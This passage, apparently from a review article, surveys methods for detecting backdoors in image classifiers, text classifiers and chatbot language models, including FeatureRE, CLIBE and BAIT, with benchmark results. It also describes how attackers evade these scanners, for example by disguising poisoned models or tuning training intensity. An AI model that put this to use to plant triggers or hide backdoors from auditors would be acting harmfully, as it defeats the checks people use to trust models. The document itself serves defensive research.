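A filter may change every picture differently and still activate the same few features in all of them. If the trigger works regardless of what the picture shows, those features must be enough to determine the class.

However, a search over features could settle on values that no image would produce. FeatureRE therefore trains a small image-to-image network F at the same time, and sets t to the average features of the images that F produces. During the search, F(x) must stay close to x, the features selected by the mask must barely vary from one altered image to the next, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. The method flags a class if the stamped features make the classifier predict that class more than 80% of the time. It needs ten clean images per class.

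The method's average detection accuracy across four kinds of trigger and three datasets was 93%. On CIFAR-10 it caught 18 of 20 models with filter triggers and 18 of 20 with warp triggers, each time with one false alarm among 20 clean models. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the model to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell to 65%, but the classifier's accuracy on clean images also dropped, from 94% to 87%, which a customer might notice.

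FeatureRE detected the presence of a trigger and also produced a substitute for it. There is decent evidence that the substitute relies on the same features inside the model as the real trigger. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the features FeatureRE had marked, the real trigger's success rate fell from an average of 97% to 0.26%. A similar repair based on Neural Cleanse's substitute square had left the original trigger largely intact. But the auditor receives a mask over features and a network that alters pictures, with no description of either.

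UNICORN, from the same group a year later, returns to the image but lets the search choose how to represent it:

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t )

Here φ converts the picture into another form and φ⁻¹ turns it back into pixels. For example, if φ separated a picture's colour balance from its content, overwriting the colour balance with a fixed t would act as a photo filter. Two neural networks serve as φ and φ⁻¹, and the search trains them together with the mask and the pattern. It keeps the constraint that the trigger must control the output whatever else the picture contains. Without this constraint, the average success of the recovered triggers on one network fell from 94% to 65%.

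The triggers that UNICORN recovered worked on an average of 95.6% of new images across eight kinds of trigger. For filter triggers on the CIFAR-10 model, UNICORN's success rate was 95% to 98%, compared with 64% to 74% for Neural Cleanse. These figures measure how well the recovered triggers work, not how often a scanner judges a model correctly. The recovered triggers also looked rather like the planted ones. A yellow patch came back in the right corner and the right colour, and a filter came back as a similar change to the whole picture. Wang and colleagues call them similar, not equal, so they count as substitutes. With a filter the difference may hardly matter, since an auditor can look at the altered picture and see roughly what the filter does.

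That would not carry over to scenery, because FeatureRE shares UNICORN's requirement that the altered image stay close to the original.

### A ram in a green meadow

Fu and colleagues tested a trigger of this kind. Their classifier recognises a sheep correctly unless it is standing in a green meadow, in which case the classifier labels it as another animal or object that the attacker chose. The meadow is ordinary image content and changes the label only when a sheep is also present.

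Fu and colleagues designed their scanner, FreeEagle, for the staff of websites that host other people's models. These staff often receive a model without any data, so FreeEagle uses no images. It examines only the last few layers, which turn features into classes. For a meadow to override the evidence for a sheep, those layers must suppress the sheep features and amplify the meadow features. Fu and colleagues argue that this slightly raises the target class's probability even when no meadow is present. Real photos vary too much to show such a small difference reliably, so FreeEagle uses optimisation to generate typical feature values for each class. It feeds these into the last layers and checks every pair of source and target classes for an unusually high target probability.

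Popovic and colleagues also used the meadow trigger and compared their scanner, DeBackdoor, with several others. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected on ImageNet-R. In every column the trigger works only on images from one source class. DF-TND is related to Neural Cleanse but starts from noise instead of clean photos.

| Scanner | Patch | Filter | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
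| Neural Cleanse | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DF-TND | 18% | 38% | 0% |
| ABS | 43% | 32% | 31% |
| FreeEagle | 74% | 78% | 62% |
| DeBackdoor | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No scanner raised false alarms on more than 5% of clean models. The older scanners did poorly on scenery (last column), but most of the difficulty in this test seems to come from restricting the trigger to one class. Neural Cleanse missed every patch here, although it caught 75% of patches on the same dataset when the trigger worked on images of all classes. It searches for a pattern that moves every image to the target, and a trigger that works only on rams will not do that, whether it is a patch or a meadow. ABS did about as well on meadows as on filters. Only DF-TND and FreeEagle did clearly worse on the meadow than on both artificial triggers, and FreeEagle's drop was modest.

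FreeEagle reached detection and nothing further. It never builds an input, so a correct verdict leaves the auditor without any picture to look at.

DeBackdoor builds inputs and needs access only to the model's outputs. The user supplies a list of templates, each describing a family of triggers, such as patches of any shape and position, patterns blended over the whole image, or warps. For each template and target class, DeBackdoor searches for the most effective trigger in that family.

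The ordinary success rate is a poor guide for such a search, because it doesn't change until some image actually flips to the target class. Popovic and colleagues therefore smooth it. For each altered image, δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. The smoothed score is the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

over a small batch of images, where λ sets how sharply the score separates success from failure. It rises as soon as an image moves closer to the target. The search changes the trigger slightly at random and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on it sometimes keeps a change that makes things worse, so that it doesn't get stuck, and after up to 10,000 steps it flags the model if the score is above 95%.

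This worked very well on warps, where the template distorted images the same way the attack did. The best warp scored between 98% and 99.9% on backdoored models and between 29% and 48% on clean ones. The perfect score on meadows is harder to explain, because none of the templates that Popovic and colleagues describe can add a meadow behind a ram, and they don't say which one found a working trigger. A green tint blended over the picture seems most likely, but that is a guess.

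They explain similar successes by suggesting that training a backdoor also installs other triggers as a by-product. In the competition models, the patches that DeBackdoor found usually worked better than the planted ones. Yet on three of the four datasets, their textures scored only 0.02 to 0.04 for similarity to the originals, where identical textures score 1 and random textures scored about 0.01. So the meadow backdoor was very probably detected through a substitute trigger. An auditor would learn that something makes this model misclassify rams, and perhaps that the trigger is greenish.

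It is also unclear how far the result extends, because the test used one concept and one source class and varied only the target class. A meadow is mostly a single colour and texture, which a blended pattern can imitate. A trigger such as "two people shaking hands" has no single colour or texture to imitate. Popovic and colleagues compare their scanner to antivirus software, which finds what is on its list and can miss a new kind of attack until someone adds it, but it isn't obvious what one would add for concepts.

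### Buying a model to test the seller

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, assume the auditor starts with much more information. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer. It sends a dataset and a training recipe to a company that trains models for a fee, then checks whether the model it gets back has a backdoor. The authority knows exactly what data a clean model would have been trained on, and it can train clean models for comparison.

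In these tests, a semantic backdoor is an extra category of natural images that the company training the model adds to one class. In one model, the class "horse" also contains fruit and vegetables, so the model labels an apple "horse". The trigger is the whole subject of the picture. A classifier with ten classes of animals and vehicles has no correct label for an apple, and clean models put such images in the chosen class at about the chance rate.

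The authority works as follows:

1. It trains 14 clean models, which differ only in their random starting points and the order of the training data, and 14 poisoned models, each with a random extra category in a random class.
2. It runs pairs of models on the same set of images and measures how much their outputs differ. The best measure was the cosine distance between the scores that the models give to each class before turning them into probabilities.
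3. It gives each model a score, the median distance from the clean models.
4. It picks the score that best separates clean from poisoned in its own collection, and judges the company's model by that threshold.

This design avoids Khaddaj and colleagues' objection about natural features. If clean training on this dataset leads a model to associate tennis balls with some class, the authority's clean models should show the same association, so it won't count as a difference. The design assumes that the authority knows the clean data, which is a strong assumption.

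The authority can run the models on the dataset's own test images, none of which come from the hidden category, or on images generated by inversion. For inversion, Berta and colleagues take a real training image of a class, such as a horse, and search for feature values that the suspect model confidently assigns to "horse" but that point in a different direction from those of the real horse. A second network then generates a natural-looking image with those features. If the model has learned to classify fruit as "horse" too, these images should start to resemble fruit.

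To test the method, they judged each of the 28 models using the other 27. The table shows how many verdicts were right for each kind of image. The models in the rows marked "hardened" were trained with slightly altered images to make them resist small disturbances.

| Dataset and network | Test images | Inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 26 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, hardened | 28 | 26 |
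| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 26 | 17 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 26 | 25 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18, hardened | 28 | 26 |
| Dog breeds, ResNet-18 | 20 | 22 |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 21 | 15 |

Guessing would get 14 of the 28 models right on average, and with so few models, any score below 19 could easily be luck. K-Arm got between 13 and 19 right on the CIFAR-10 and Imagenette models trained with ResNet-18. Ex-Ray, the scanner from Liu and colleagues' paper on symmetric feature differencing, never got more than 17 right on Imagenette.

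In most rows, the ordinary test images did as well as the inverted ones or better. A poisoned model therefore differs measurably from clean ones even on pictures of horses and trucks, and the authority can often detect the backdoor without testing images that resemble the trigger. On faces, however, inversion did no better than chance. The extra category there was a stranger whom the model classified as one of the people it was trained to identify. The original training images did best, with 24 right.

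A company that knew about the test could try to hide the difference. Berta and colleagues simulated this by training the poisoned model to imitate a clean model's outputs on ordinary images while keeping the backdoor. This disguise targets the comparison on test images, and the comparison on inverted images was now more accurate. Across 50 models (25 clean, 10 with a plain backdoor and 15 with a disguised one), inverted images gave 43 correct verdicts and test images gave 37. K-Arm gave 25, no better than random guessing.

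The disguised models that imitated most closely also responded less reliably to their trigger. The comparison includes only disguised models whose backdoor still worked at least a quarter of the time, and Berta and colleagues say they cannot rule out a better disguise. Still, the comparison is fairly good evidence that searching for the trigger helps when the attacker has hidden the more obvious signs of a backdoor.

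The study shows that the backdoor can be detected, but it is less certain that anyone learns the concept. Berta and colleagues print the inverted images for the horse model, and those for the class "horse" do look like fruit, though less so when the company disguised the backdoor most heavily. This is the nearest that any of these methods comes to concept recovery, because a person could look at the pictures and propose "fruit". But Berta and colleagues already knew the answer, and they did not show the images to people who didn't. Nor did they check whether a guess from the images predicted how the model would treat new pictures. A viewer might well guess "round red things", and would have to test the model on pictures of a tomato, a cricket ball and a leek to check that guess.

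The method also has practical limits. Training the reference models takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model, although the authority can reuse them as long as the task stays secret. A company that saves money by training for too short a time could cause a false alarm. The method also doesn't work for someone who downloads a finished model trained on private data, since that person can't train the clean models to compare it with.

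### Concepts as triggers in CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions. It can be used as a classifier by comparing a picture with the name of each class, and people often adapt it to a task by training a small add-on while leaving the main model unchanged. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for classifiers adapted this way.

For each candidate class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a single perturbation that makes the model assign unrelated photos to that class. The perturbation can change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, which is too little to notice. The search requires 1,000 unlabelled photos and tries to widen the gap between the candidate class's score and that of its closest rival. The perturbation should be easier to find and succeed more often for a backdoored class, so CLIP-Inspector combines ease of finding and success rate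 into one score per class. It flags the model if one class's combined score is more than two standard deviations above the average.

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly, compared with the 40 that a scanner would get right by flagging every model. It missed two of the 40 backdoored models and raised a false alarm on one of the ten clean ones. Retraining the models to ignore the disturbance cut the real trigger's success rate from 84% to 6% on average. CLIP-Inspector therefore detected backdoors and found useful substitutes for their triggers, which were patterns spread over the whole image, including warps.

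Jindal and colleagues state that they have not tested it on semantic triggers. They add that nobody had yet demonstrated such attacks on CLIP, but *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) had done so the year before. Its triggers are concepts that a picture already contains, such as an engine, a mirror or a cushion, so the photo stays unaltered. The model assigns pictures that show the concept strongly to the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10 this worked on nearly all such pictures, while accuracy on other pictures stayed high.

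Hu and colleagues ran two existing scanners, SSL-Cleanse and DECREE, on ten of these models, each with a different concept as its trigger. SSL-Cleanse flagged only the model with "mirror" as its trigger, and DECREE flagged none. Neither scanner was reliable even at detection, as one would expect from the mask formula, because both search for a small patch that imitates the trigger. Hu and colleagues report no results for clean models, so the one success could be a false alarm.

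The test may understate the scanners' accuracy. One of the ten trigger concepts is "airplane", which is also the target class in the paper's other CIFAR-10 experiments with these concepts. If this test uses the same target class, the backdoor only makes that model classify airplanes correctly, and a scanner that reports that model as clean has not made a mistake.

The trigger concepts are also less clear than their names suggest. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, so probably few of them contain an oven or an air conditioner, two more of the ten triggers. Hu and colleagues used software to score each picture for each concept and selected the highest-scoring ones. The "oven" model's trigger is therefore whatever produces a high oven score in this dataset. An auditor might predict the model's behaviour better by describing what the selected pictures have in common than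 by naming the trigger "oven", even though that is the correct label.

Nobody seems to have run CLIP-Inspector on these models. A change of 4 parts in 255 is too small to draw a mirror, but faint changes to an image can still shift a model's features a long way. If the search happened to raise the features that CLIP uses for mirrors, it could trigger the backdoor. The scanner would then flag the right class, but the auditor would see no mirror in the picture.

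## Controlled tests on text classifiers

A text classifier sorts writing into a few classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, so a scanner can try each class as the payload, as it can with images. Text inputs are harder to search than images because gradient descent relies on small changes, and a word can't be moved slightly toward another word the way a pixel can be made slightly greener.

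### Searching for words by gradient descent

PICCOLO and DBS, both from 2022, get around this by searching over mixtures of words. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, introduced DBS. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it does anything else. DBS represents each unknown trigger token as a weighted average of the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary:

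Σ α_j · e(c_j), where α_j = exp(w_j/λ) / Σ_k exp(w_k/λ)

Here e(c_j) is the embedding of token c_j. The weights α_j are positive and add up to 1, so they work like probabilities that the trigger contains each token. BERT, a 2018 language model that many of these tests use, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers w_j to lower the loss. The loss is the average of −log p over a set of clean texts from other classes, where p is the probability that the model gives to the candidate class once the mixture is attached to a text.

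The mixture with the lowest loss often combines small amounts of many tokens, so it matches no real token and nobody could type it. DBS controls this with a temperature, λ. If two tokens have w = 2 and w = 1, their weights in the mixture are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but about 0.99995 and 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature pushes the search towards real tokens, but it also makes the loss so uneven that the search gets stuck.

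DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it only while the loss stays small. Shen and colleagues reason that the planted trigger must give a small loss at every temperature, so a result with a large loss cannot be that trigger. When the loss is large, DBS moves to a random point or raises the temperature again. It flags the model if the smallest loss for any class falls below a threshold.

PICCOLO searches over whole words, whereas DBS searches over tokens. According to Zeng and colleagues, PICCOLO also waits before forcing the weights to add up to 1, which gives it a larger space to search. It decides whether a model has a backdoor by analysing how sharply the model discriminates on the likely trigger words. When Zeng and colleagues compared scanners, they used a simpler score, the attack success rate of the words PICCOLO found.

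Since both methods search only for words, they could detect a style backdoor only through a substitute trigger.

### Three triggers with no fixed phrase

Researchers have mostly tested text scanners on three abstract triggers.

One semantic trigger is writing style, such as that of poetry or song lyrics. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, someone complains about paying a thousand dollars to hear that their dog has kidney failure. The poetic version is "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles".

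Another trigger is the sentence structure from Hidden Killer, in which a subordinate clause is followed by a comma, a subject and a verb, as in "If you have a place in your heart for Smokey Robinson, you can resist."

A fluency trigger is a passage written by a language model. Such passages tend to have lower perplexity than human writing, meaning that each next word is easier for a language model to predict. In one example, a commenter says he is gay, and a backdoored classifier wrongly labels the comment toxic. Adding a machine-written passage that begins "I am not ashamed of it. I am not ashamed of my gender" changes the label to non-toxic. The added passage differs from text to text, so a search for fixed words has no single passage to find.

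All three triggers concern how a text is written. None of the studies in this section used a topic, such as fruit, as the trigger, so their results provide little direct evidence about topic triggers.

### Changing the weights instead of the text

Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE for these triggers. It searches for a small change to the model, rather than for a text. This change must make the model treat ordinary texts as if they contained the trigger, and CLIBE then checks how widely the change works.

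1. CLIBE collects reference texts, by default from Wikipedia, that the suspect model classifies with high confidence. It keeps up to 500 per class.
2. It picks a source class and a target class, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", and sets aside up to 80 reference texts from the source class.
3. It alters the weights of one attention layer, where the model combines information from different tokens, until the model assigns those few texts to the target class. A cap keeps the change small. The search also favours changes that give the texts similar internal representations, as triggered texts tend to have.
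4. It runs the altered model on the remaining reference texts from the source class. For each one it computes a margin, the score of the target class minus the highest score of any other class.
5. It sorts the margins into bins of width 0.5 and computes their entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of margins in bin i. The entropy is low when the margins are close together.
6. It repeats this for every pair of classes and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0.

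If all the margins fall in one bin, the entropy is 0. If they spread evenly over eight bins, it is log 8 (about 2.08), just above the threshold. In a case study on toxic comments, a classifier with a style backdoor had an entropy of 1.11 and a clean one had 2.89.

A large language model can easily memorise 80 texts, so step 3 needs a further restriction. CLIBE lets the altered weights affect only the first ten token positions. It fills the other positions with activations from running a different reference text through the unaltered model. A weight change that works under these conditions has to be fairly general.

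Entropy can reveal a trigger that the average margin would miss. An attacker could keep the average low by training the model to be only slightly confident when the trigger is present, but the margins would still be close together, so the entropy would still be low.

CLIBE can do without a description of the trigger because a change to the weights can have the same effect as a change to the text. Zeng and colleagues prove this for a very simple classifier that multiplies its input by a set of weights w. Let x be the average input from the source class, and let v be the shift that the trigger causes. If v is small and at right angles to x, then there are weights w′ close to w for which

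w′ · x = w · (x + v)

The altered model therefore treats an ordinary text as the original model treats a triggered one. If a clean model is accurate and its classes are far enough apart, no equally small change to its weights has this effect. The search is only for w′, so it does not require knowing v.

The theorem assumes that inputs are normally distributed and that v is less than about 18% as long as x. It would apply equally to a fixed pattern that shifted every input by v. So the theorem supports searching the weights, but it doesn't show that abstract triggers are easier to expose this way than fixed ones.

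Most of CLIBE's success seems to come from altering the weights. When Zeng and colleagues skipped that step on news classifiers, the scanner caught 2.5% to 37.5% of the backdoored models, compared with 80% to 100% for the full method. Replacing the entropy with another summary of the margins made much less difference, and on one type of model the replacement caught more backdoors.

### How the scanners compared

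Zeng and colleagues report a benchmark of 1,080 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers, though the backdoored count in their conference slides is 1,544. They built the classifiers from BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, for four tasks: judging film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, judging Yelp reviews, spotting toxic comments, and sorting news articles into four topics.

The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner caught, as a range over the four tasks. Each rate comes from 40 backdoored models, and no scanner wrongly flagged more than 10% of the matching clean models.

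| Trigger and model | PICCOLO | DBS | CLIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, BERT | 7.5–45% | 0–42.5% | 95–100% |
| Style, RoBERTa | 0–15% | 0–100% | 85–100% |
| Structure, BERT | 10–67.5% | 0–45% | 75–100% |
| Structure, RoBERTa | 0–52.5% | 0–50% | 80–100% |
| Fluency, BERT | 20–92.5% | 15–90% | 90–100% |
| Fluency, RoBERTa | 0–50% | 42.5–100% | 90–100% |

The comparison gave the older scanners an advantage. Zeng and colleagues set each older scanner's threshold to the value that worked best on the test models while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 10%. They kept CLIBE's threshold at 2.0, although they had used other clean models to choose its layer and the size of the permitted change. CLIBE took a little over six minutes to scan a two-class BERT model, about as long as PICCOLO.

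PICCOLO failed in two ways. On the film, Yelp and news classifiers, the words it found often worked on too few texts to look suspicious. On the toxic-comment classifiers, it tended to find words that also worked well on clean models.

DBS did surprisingly well in a few cases. It caught all 40 style-triggered RoBERTa models trained on SST-2, with no false alarms among the 40 clean ones. Although a style has no fixed words, some mixture of tokens evidently moved texts into the target class far more easily in the backdoored models. But DBS caught only one of the 40 style-triggered RoBERTa models trained on Yelp reviews, another sentiment task, and 13 of the 40 BERT models trained on SST-2. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

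CLIBE wasn't always the best scanner either. Zeng and colleagues adapted FreeEagle, the image scanner that needs no data, to text. Among RoBERTa models for toxic comments, it detected 92.5% of those with structure triggers and raised no false alarms, while CLIBE detected 82.5% and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean models.

CLIBE's weakest results came from triggers that work only on texts from one class. Zeng and colleagues tested 48 BERT news classifiers for each kind of trigger. CLIBE caught 96% of the style backdoors and 75% of the fluency backdoors, but only 58% of the structure backdoors. At the same false-alarm rate, PICCOLO caught 54% of the structure backdoors, two fewer models than CLIBE, but it separated backdoored from clean models slightly better across all possible thresholds.

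Zeng and colleagues also tested CLIBE against attackers who knew how it worked. Some spread out the model's confidence on triggered texts, and others kept the backdoor out of the layer that CLIBE alters. CLIBE still caught more than 90% of the models in most of these tests, and on average more than 70% of the structure-triggered models whose confidence was spread out. CLIBE's own developers designed these attacks, so someone more motivated to defeat it might find a better one.

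### A verdict without a concept

CLIBE outputs a pair of classes, an entropy and a set of altered weights. An auditor might learn from these that something makes a model label toxic comments as harmless, but not whether the trigger is poetry, a subordinate clause or machine-written text. The auditor would also have no example of a triggered comment. In the terms used for images, CLIBE detects the backdoor but finds neither a substitute trigger nor the concept.

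The auditor can guess the rest by trying candidates, as Zeng and colleagues did when they scanned released models. They tested each flagged model on texts with the three kinds of trigger they already knew. This method wouldn't identify a trigger of a fourth kind, such as a particular topic.

The altered weights may contain more information than CLIBE extracts. In the case study on toxic comments, the altered backdoored model gave ordinary toxic comments internal representations similar to those of comments with the real trigger. An auditor could perhaps search a large collection of texts for those to which the unaltered model gives similar representations, and look for what they have in common. Zeng and colleagues don't try this, and one case study is weak evidence that it would work.

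CLIBE can also help when a word search returns the wrong words. Zeng and colleagues planted long fixed phrases in 40 BERT models, and PICCOLO missed 12 of the models, often because it had recovered none of the planted words. When they attached PICCOLO's words to the reference texts and then altered the weights, the number missed fell to eight, although the recovered trigger was no more accurate.

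### How strongly the backdoor was trained

Detection rates also depend on how researchers train the backdoored models. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied training intensity, meaning how hard they pushed the model to learn the backdoor. They planted triggers in RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech, using a rare word, a natural sentence and a sentence structure. The detectors they tested were PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier that learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones using statistics of their weights.

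They first ran the three detectors on 140 models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, and the other two caught 69% each. They then trained their own models at typical, lower and higher intensities. Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, both the lower and the higher intensity made backdoors harder to detect than the typical intensity in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

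The backdoors still worked, with an attack success rate of at least 74% at every intensity, and the models kept a clean accuracy of 91% to 95%. An attacker might well accept this performance to avoid detection.

Weak and strong training cause different problems for a word search. Yan and colleagues examined models with a natural sentence as the trigger. In the weakly trained model, the loss at the planted trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 at the typical intensity. This is high enough that a search could find the exact sentence and still reject it as a trigger. In the strongly trained model, only the exact sentence worked as a trigger. The loss was nearly flat over a wide area around it, so the gradient provided almost no guidance for the search.

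This explanation assumes there is an exact sentence to find, and Yan and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis for the structure trigger, which has no such sentence. They found that detection rates varied widely between triggers and datasets, even at the typical intensity. PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review models, although it had done well on sentiment models from the competition. The rates cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how many false alarms the detectors would raise on clean models for the same tasks.

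This study didn't include CLIBE, but Zeng and colleagues ran a partial check by training toxic-comment models on fewer triggered examples. When the models had a tenth of the usual number, CLIBE detected 80% of the fluency backdoors, and the attack success rate fell from 97% to about 85%. The result is encouraging for weakly trained backdoors, but the check didn't cover strongly trained ones, or style and structure triggers. The high detection rates in the CLIBE benchmark are best read as rates for backdoors trained in the usual way.

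### Newer methods that search for words

Work on word searches has continued. Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, add a preference for fluent text. Their method, SemInv, searches for five tokens that minimise

ℓ_inversion + λ · ( |ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| + ℓ(t) )

Here ℓ_inversion is the usual loss, and ℓ measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The original text is x, the candidate trigger is t, and x′ is the original text with t attached. The extra terms, weighted by λ, penalise triggers that read badly or disrupt the original text.

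In one TrojAI model, the planted trigger was the word "tale", but "marven" gave a lower loss, so an ordinary search would return "marven" instead. With the fluency terms, the search moved to "tale".

Xie and colleagues also try to separate real triggers from phrases that fool a clean model. They move each recovered trigger to different positions, try it on different source classes and shorten it. These changes tend to affect a trigger's success more when the model is backdoored, so large variation counts as evidence of a backdoor. On competition models for three language tasks, SemInv was about one to three percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method.

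Xie and colleagues discuss style triggers but don't test them. Apart from the competition models, they tested triggers consisting of rare words, a fixed sentence, a combination of several words, synonym substitutions and a sentence structure. SemInv did better than the older scanners on most of these, but it attaches five tokens to a text, so it can't represent the structure trigger itself. "Semantic" in the paper's title refers to keeping the text fluent and its meaning intact, not to recovering a concept. Xie and colleagues concede that the accuracy of the recovered words remains limited.

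*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further in recovering planted words. It tested five backdoored and five clean copies of a small language model. The trigger was "Tell me seriously", and in the best case the search ranked that exact phrase first, ahead of "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, extended the approach to language models with up to 4 billion parameters, used as classifiers. Their starting point is that many words move a classifier for ordinary reasons. Adding "captivating" to a hostile film review makes any sentiment model lean towards "positive", and a search that ranks words by their effect will put such words at the top. CSO-LLM therefore scores a candidate trigger z for class t as

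J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

and looks for low values. M(z) is the probability of a text's own class minus the probability of class t once z is attached, averaged over clean texts. C(z) measures whether z moves the model's internal activations in the same direction as ordinary texts of class t. A word like "captivating" does, so it gets a penalty. In one backdoored film-review model, "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens by M alone and second by J. "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

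CSO-LLM's search builds a trigger one token at a time. Over eight combinations of model and dataset, it flagged six to ten of every ten backdoored models and identified the right target class, with at most two false alarms among ten clean models. Whenever ten models shared the trigger "Tell me seriously", it recovered at least 22 of the 30 planted tokens, while DBS rarely recovered more than three. But it was much slower, taking 1,400 minutes on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with eight minutes for DBS.

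CLIBE did badly when Li and colleagues ran it on the same models, flagging all ten clean models in four of the eight combinations. The planted triggers were all fixed, and Zeng and colleagues recommend altering a different part of the network for fixed triggers. Li and colleagues also had to reduce the size of the permitted change because the original setting didn't work on one of the newer model families. The test suggests that CLIBE's settings may not carry over to newer models without further tuning, but it doesn't measure how well CLIBE detects abstract triggers.

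The main triggers in CSO-LLM's tests were "Tell me seriously" and the token "mb", so its success is not direct evidence about style or topic triggers. Its failure on "fabulous magnificent" is more relevant. Li and colleagues planted this phrase as a trigger for the class "positive", and the scanner detected none of the ten models. They also tried 20 other words of praise in its place, such as "outstanding" and "delightful". These set off the payload at a median rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models whose trigger was "Tell me seriously". The models had apparently learned something broader than the planted phrase, closer to the concept of lavish praise.

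The penalty that removes misleading words also steers the search away from a trigger like this one, because praise naturally goes with positive reviews. A topic trigger could cause the same problem if the topic tends to go with the target class, as prize-winning films do with good reviews. An input filter removed "fabulous" and "magnificent" because they looked out of place in a hostile review, but it would have nothing to remove from a hostile review of a prize-winning film.

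## Controlled tests of scanners for generative language models

A scanner for a classifier can try each class as the payload, but a chatbot's payload could be almost any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), give the example of a seven-token piece of political propaganda. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^7 texts of that length, or about 3 × 10^31. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in CSO-LLM by using language models only as classifiers, with a fixed one-token answer for each class.

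Searching for the trigger would be hard even if the defender knew the payload. The trigger has to consist of real tokens and work on many prompts. It also has to make every token of the payload likely, because one wrong token can change the rest of the answer. Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the payload together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until different prompts produced the same next token, treated that token as part of the payload, then moved on to the next. They tested four existing optimisation methods this way, including DBS, on a model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and payload.

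### Searching for the payload

BAIT searches for the payload, not the trigger. A model trained to produce a certain sentence also learns to predict each token of that sentence from the ones before it. If someone starts the model's answer with the first word or two of the payload, the model tends to finish the sentence even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues give an approximate lower bound for this tendency. Let the payload have m tokens, and let Q(t) be the average probability that the model produces token t of the payload, given an arbitrary prompt and the payload's earlier tokens. Then

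Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

Here ε is the share of training examples that contain the trigger, |V| is the vocabulary size, α is the average probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability of the correct answer on ordinary examples. Because |V| is large, the second term in the denominator is usually negligible, so the bound is about α^((t+1)/m). If α is 0.8 and the payload has ten tokens, the bound is still 0.78 at the last token.

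The proof assumes that the trigger and the payload occur only together in the training data. Shen and colleagues define the trigger as a string, but the proof does not use the string's wording, so it should also hold when the trigger is a concept.

The search works as follows:

1. BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and makes the same token the start of every answer.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and computes their entropy. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, one token clearly leads and BAIT adds it. If the entropy is 1.0 or more, BAIT abandons the sequence.
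3. If the entropy is in between, BAIT tries the five likeliest tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable.
4. It continues for up to 20 tokens and computes the Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens it added.
5. It repeats this for every possible starting token, and flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

BAIT had to look one token ahead to recover one model's payload, "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token ended up with a sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after it, while the most likely token after "are" had a probability of only 0.17.

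BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models, while the five search methods that Shen and colleagues adapted averaged 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing would get 0.5. BAIT also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in a language-model round of the TrojAI competition. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it did so again without tuning after the organisers revised the round. BAIT needs only the model's token probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also run it on three backdoored OpenAI models through the company's interface, and it flagged all three.

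Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own backdoored models. It detected 92% of the models in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. BAIT often chose a string with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

### When the payload has no fixed wording

BAIT assumes that the payload is the same text every time. Shen and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly by training four models to praise someone called Michael in 10 or 20 different wordings. Two of the backdoors worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, and BAIT flagged both. It missed the other two, which worked about half the time and had Q-scores of 0.84 and 0.53, below the threshold. The recovered text praised Michael in all four cases. BAIT can therefore handle some variation, at least when every version is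 a short sentence with the same meaning.

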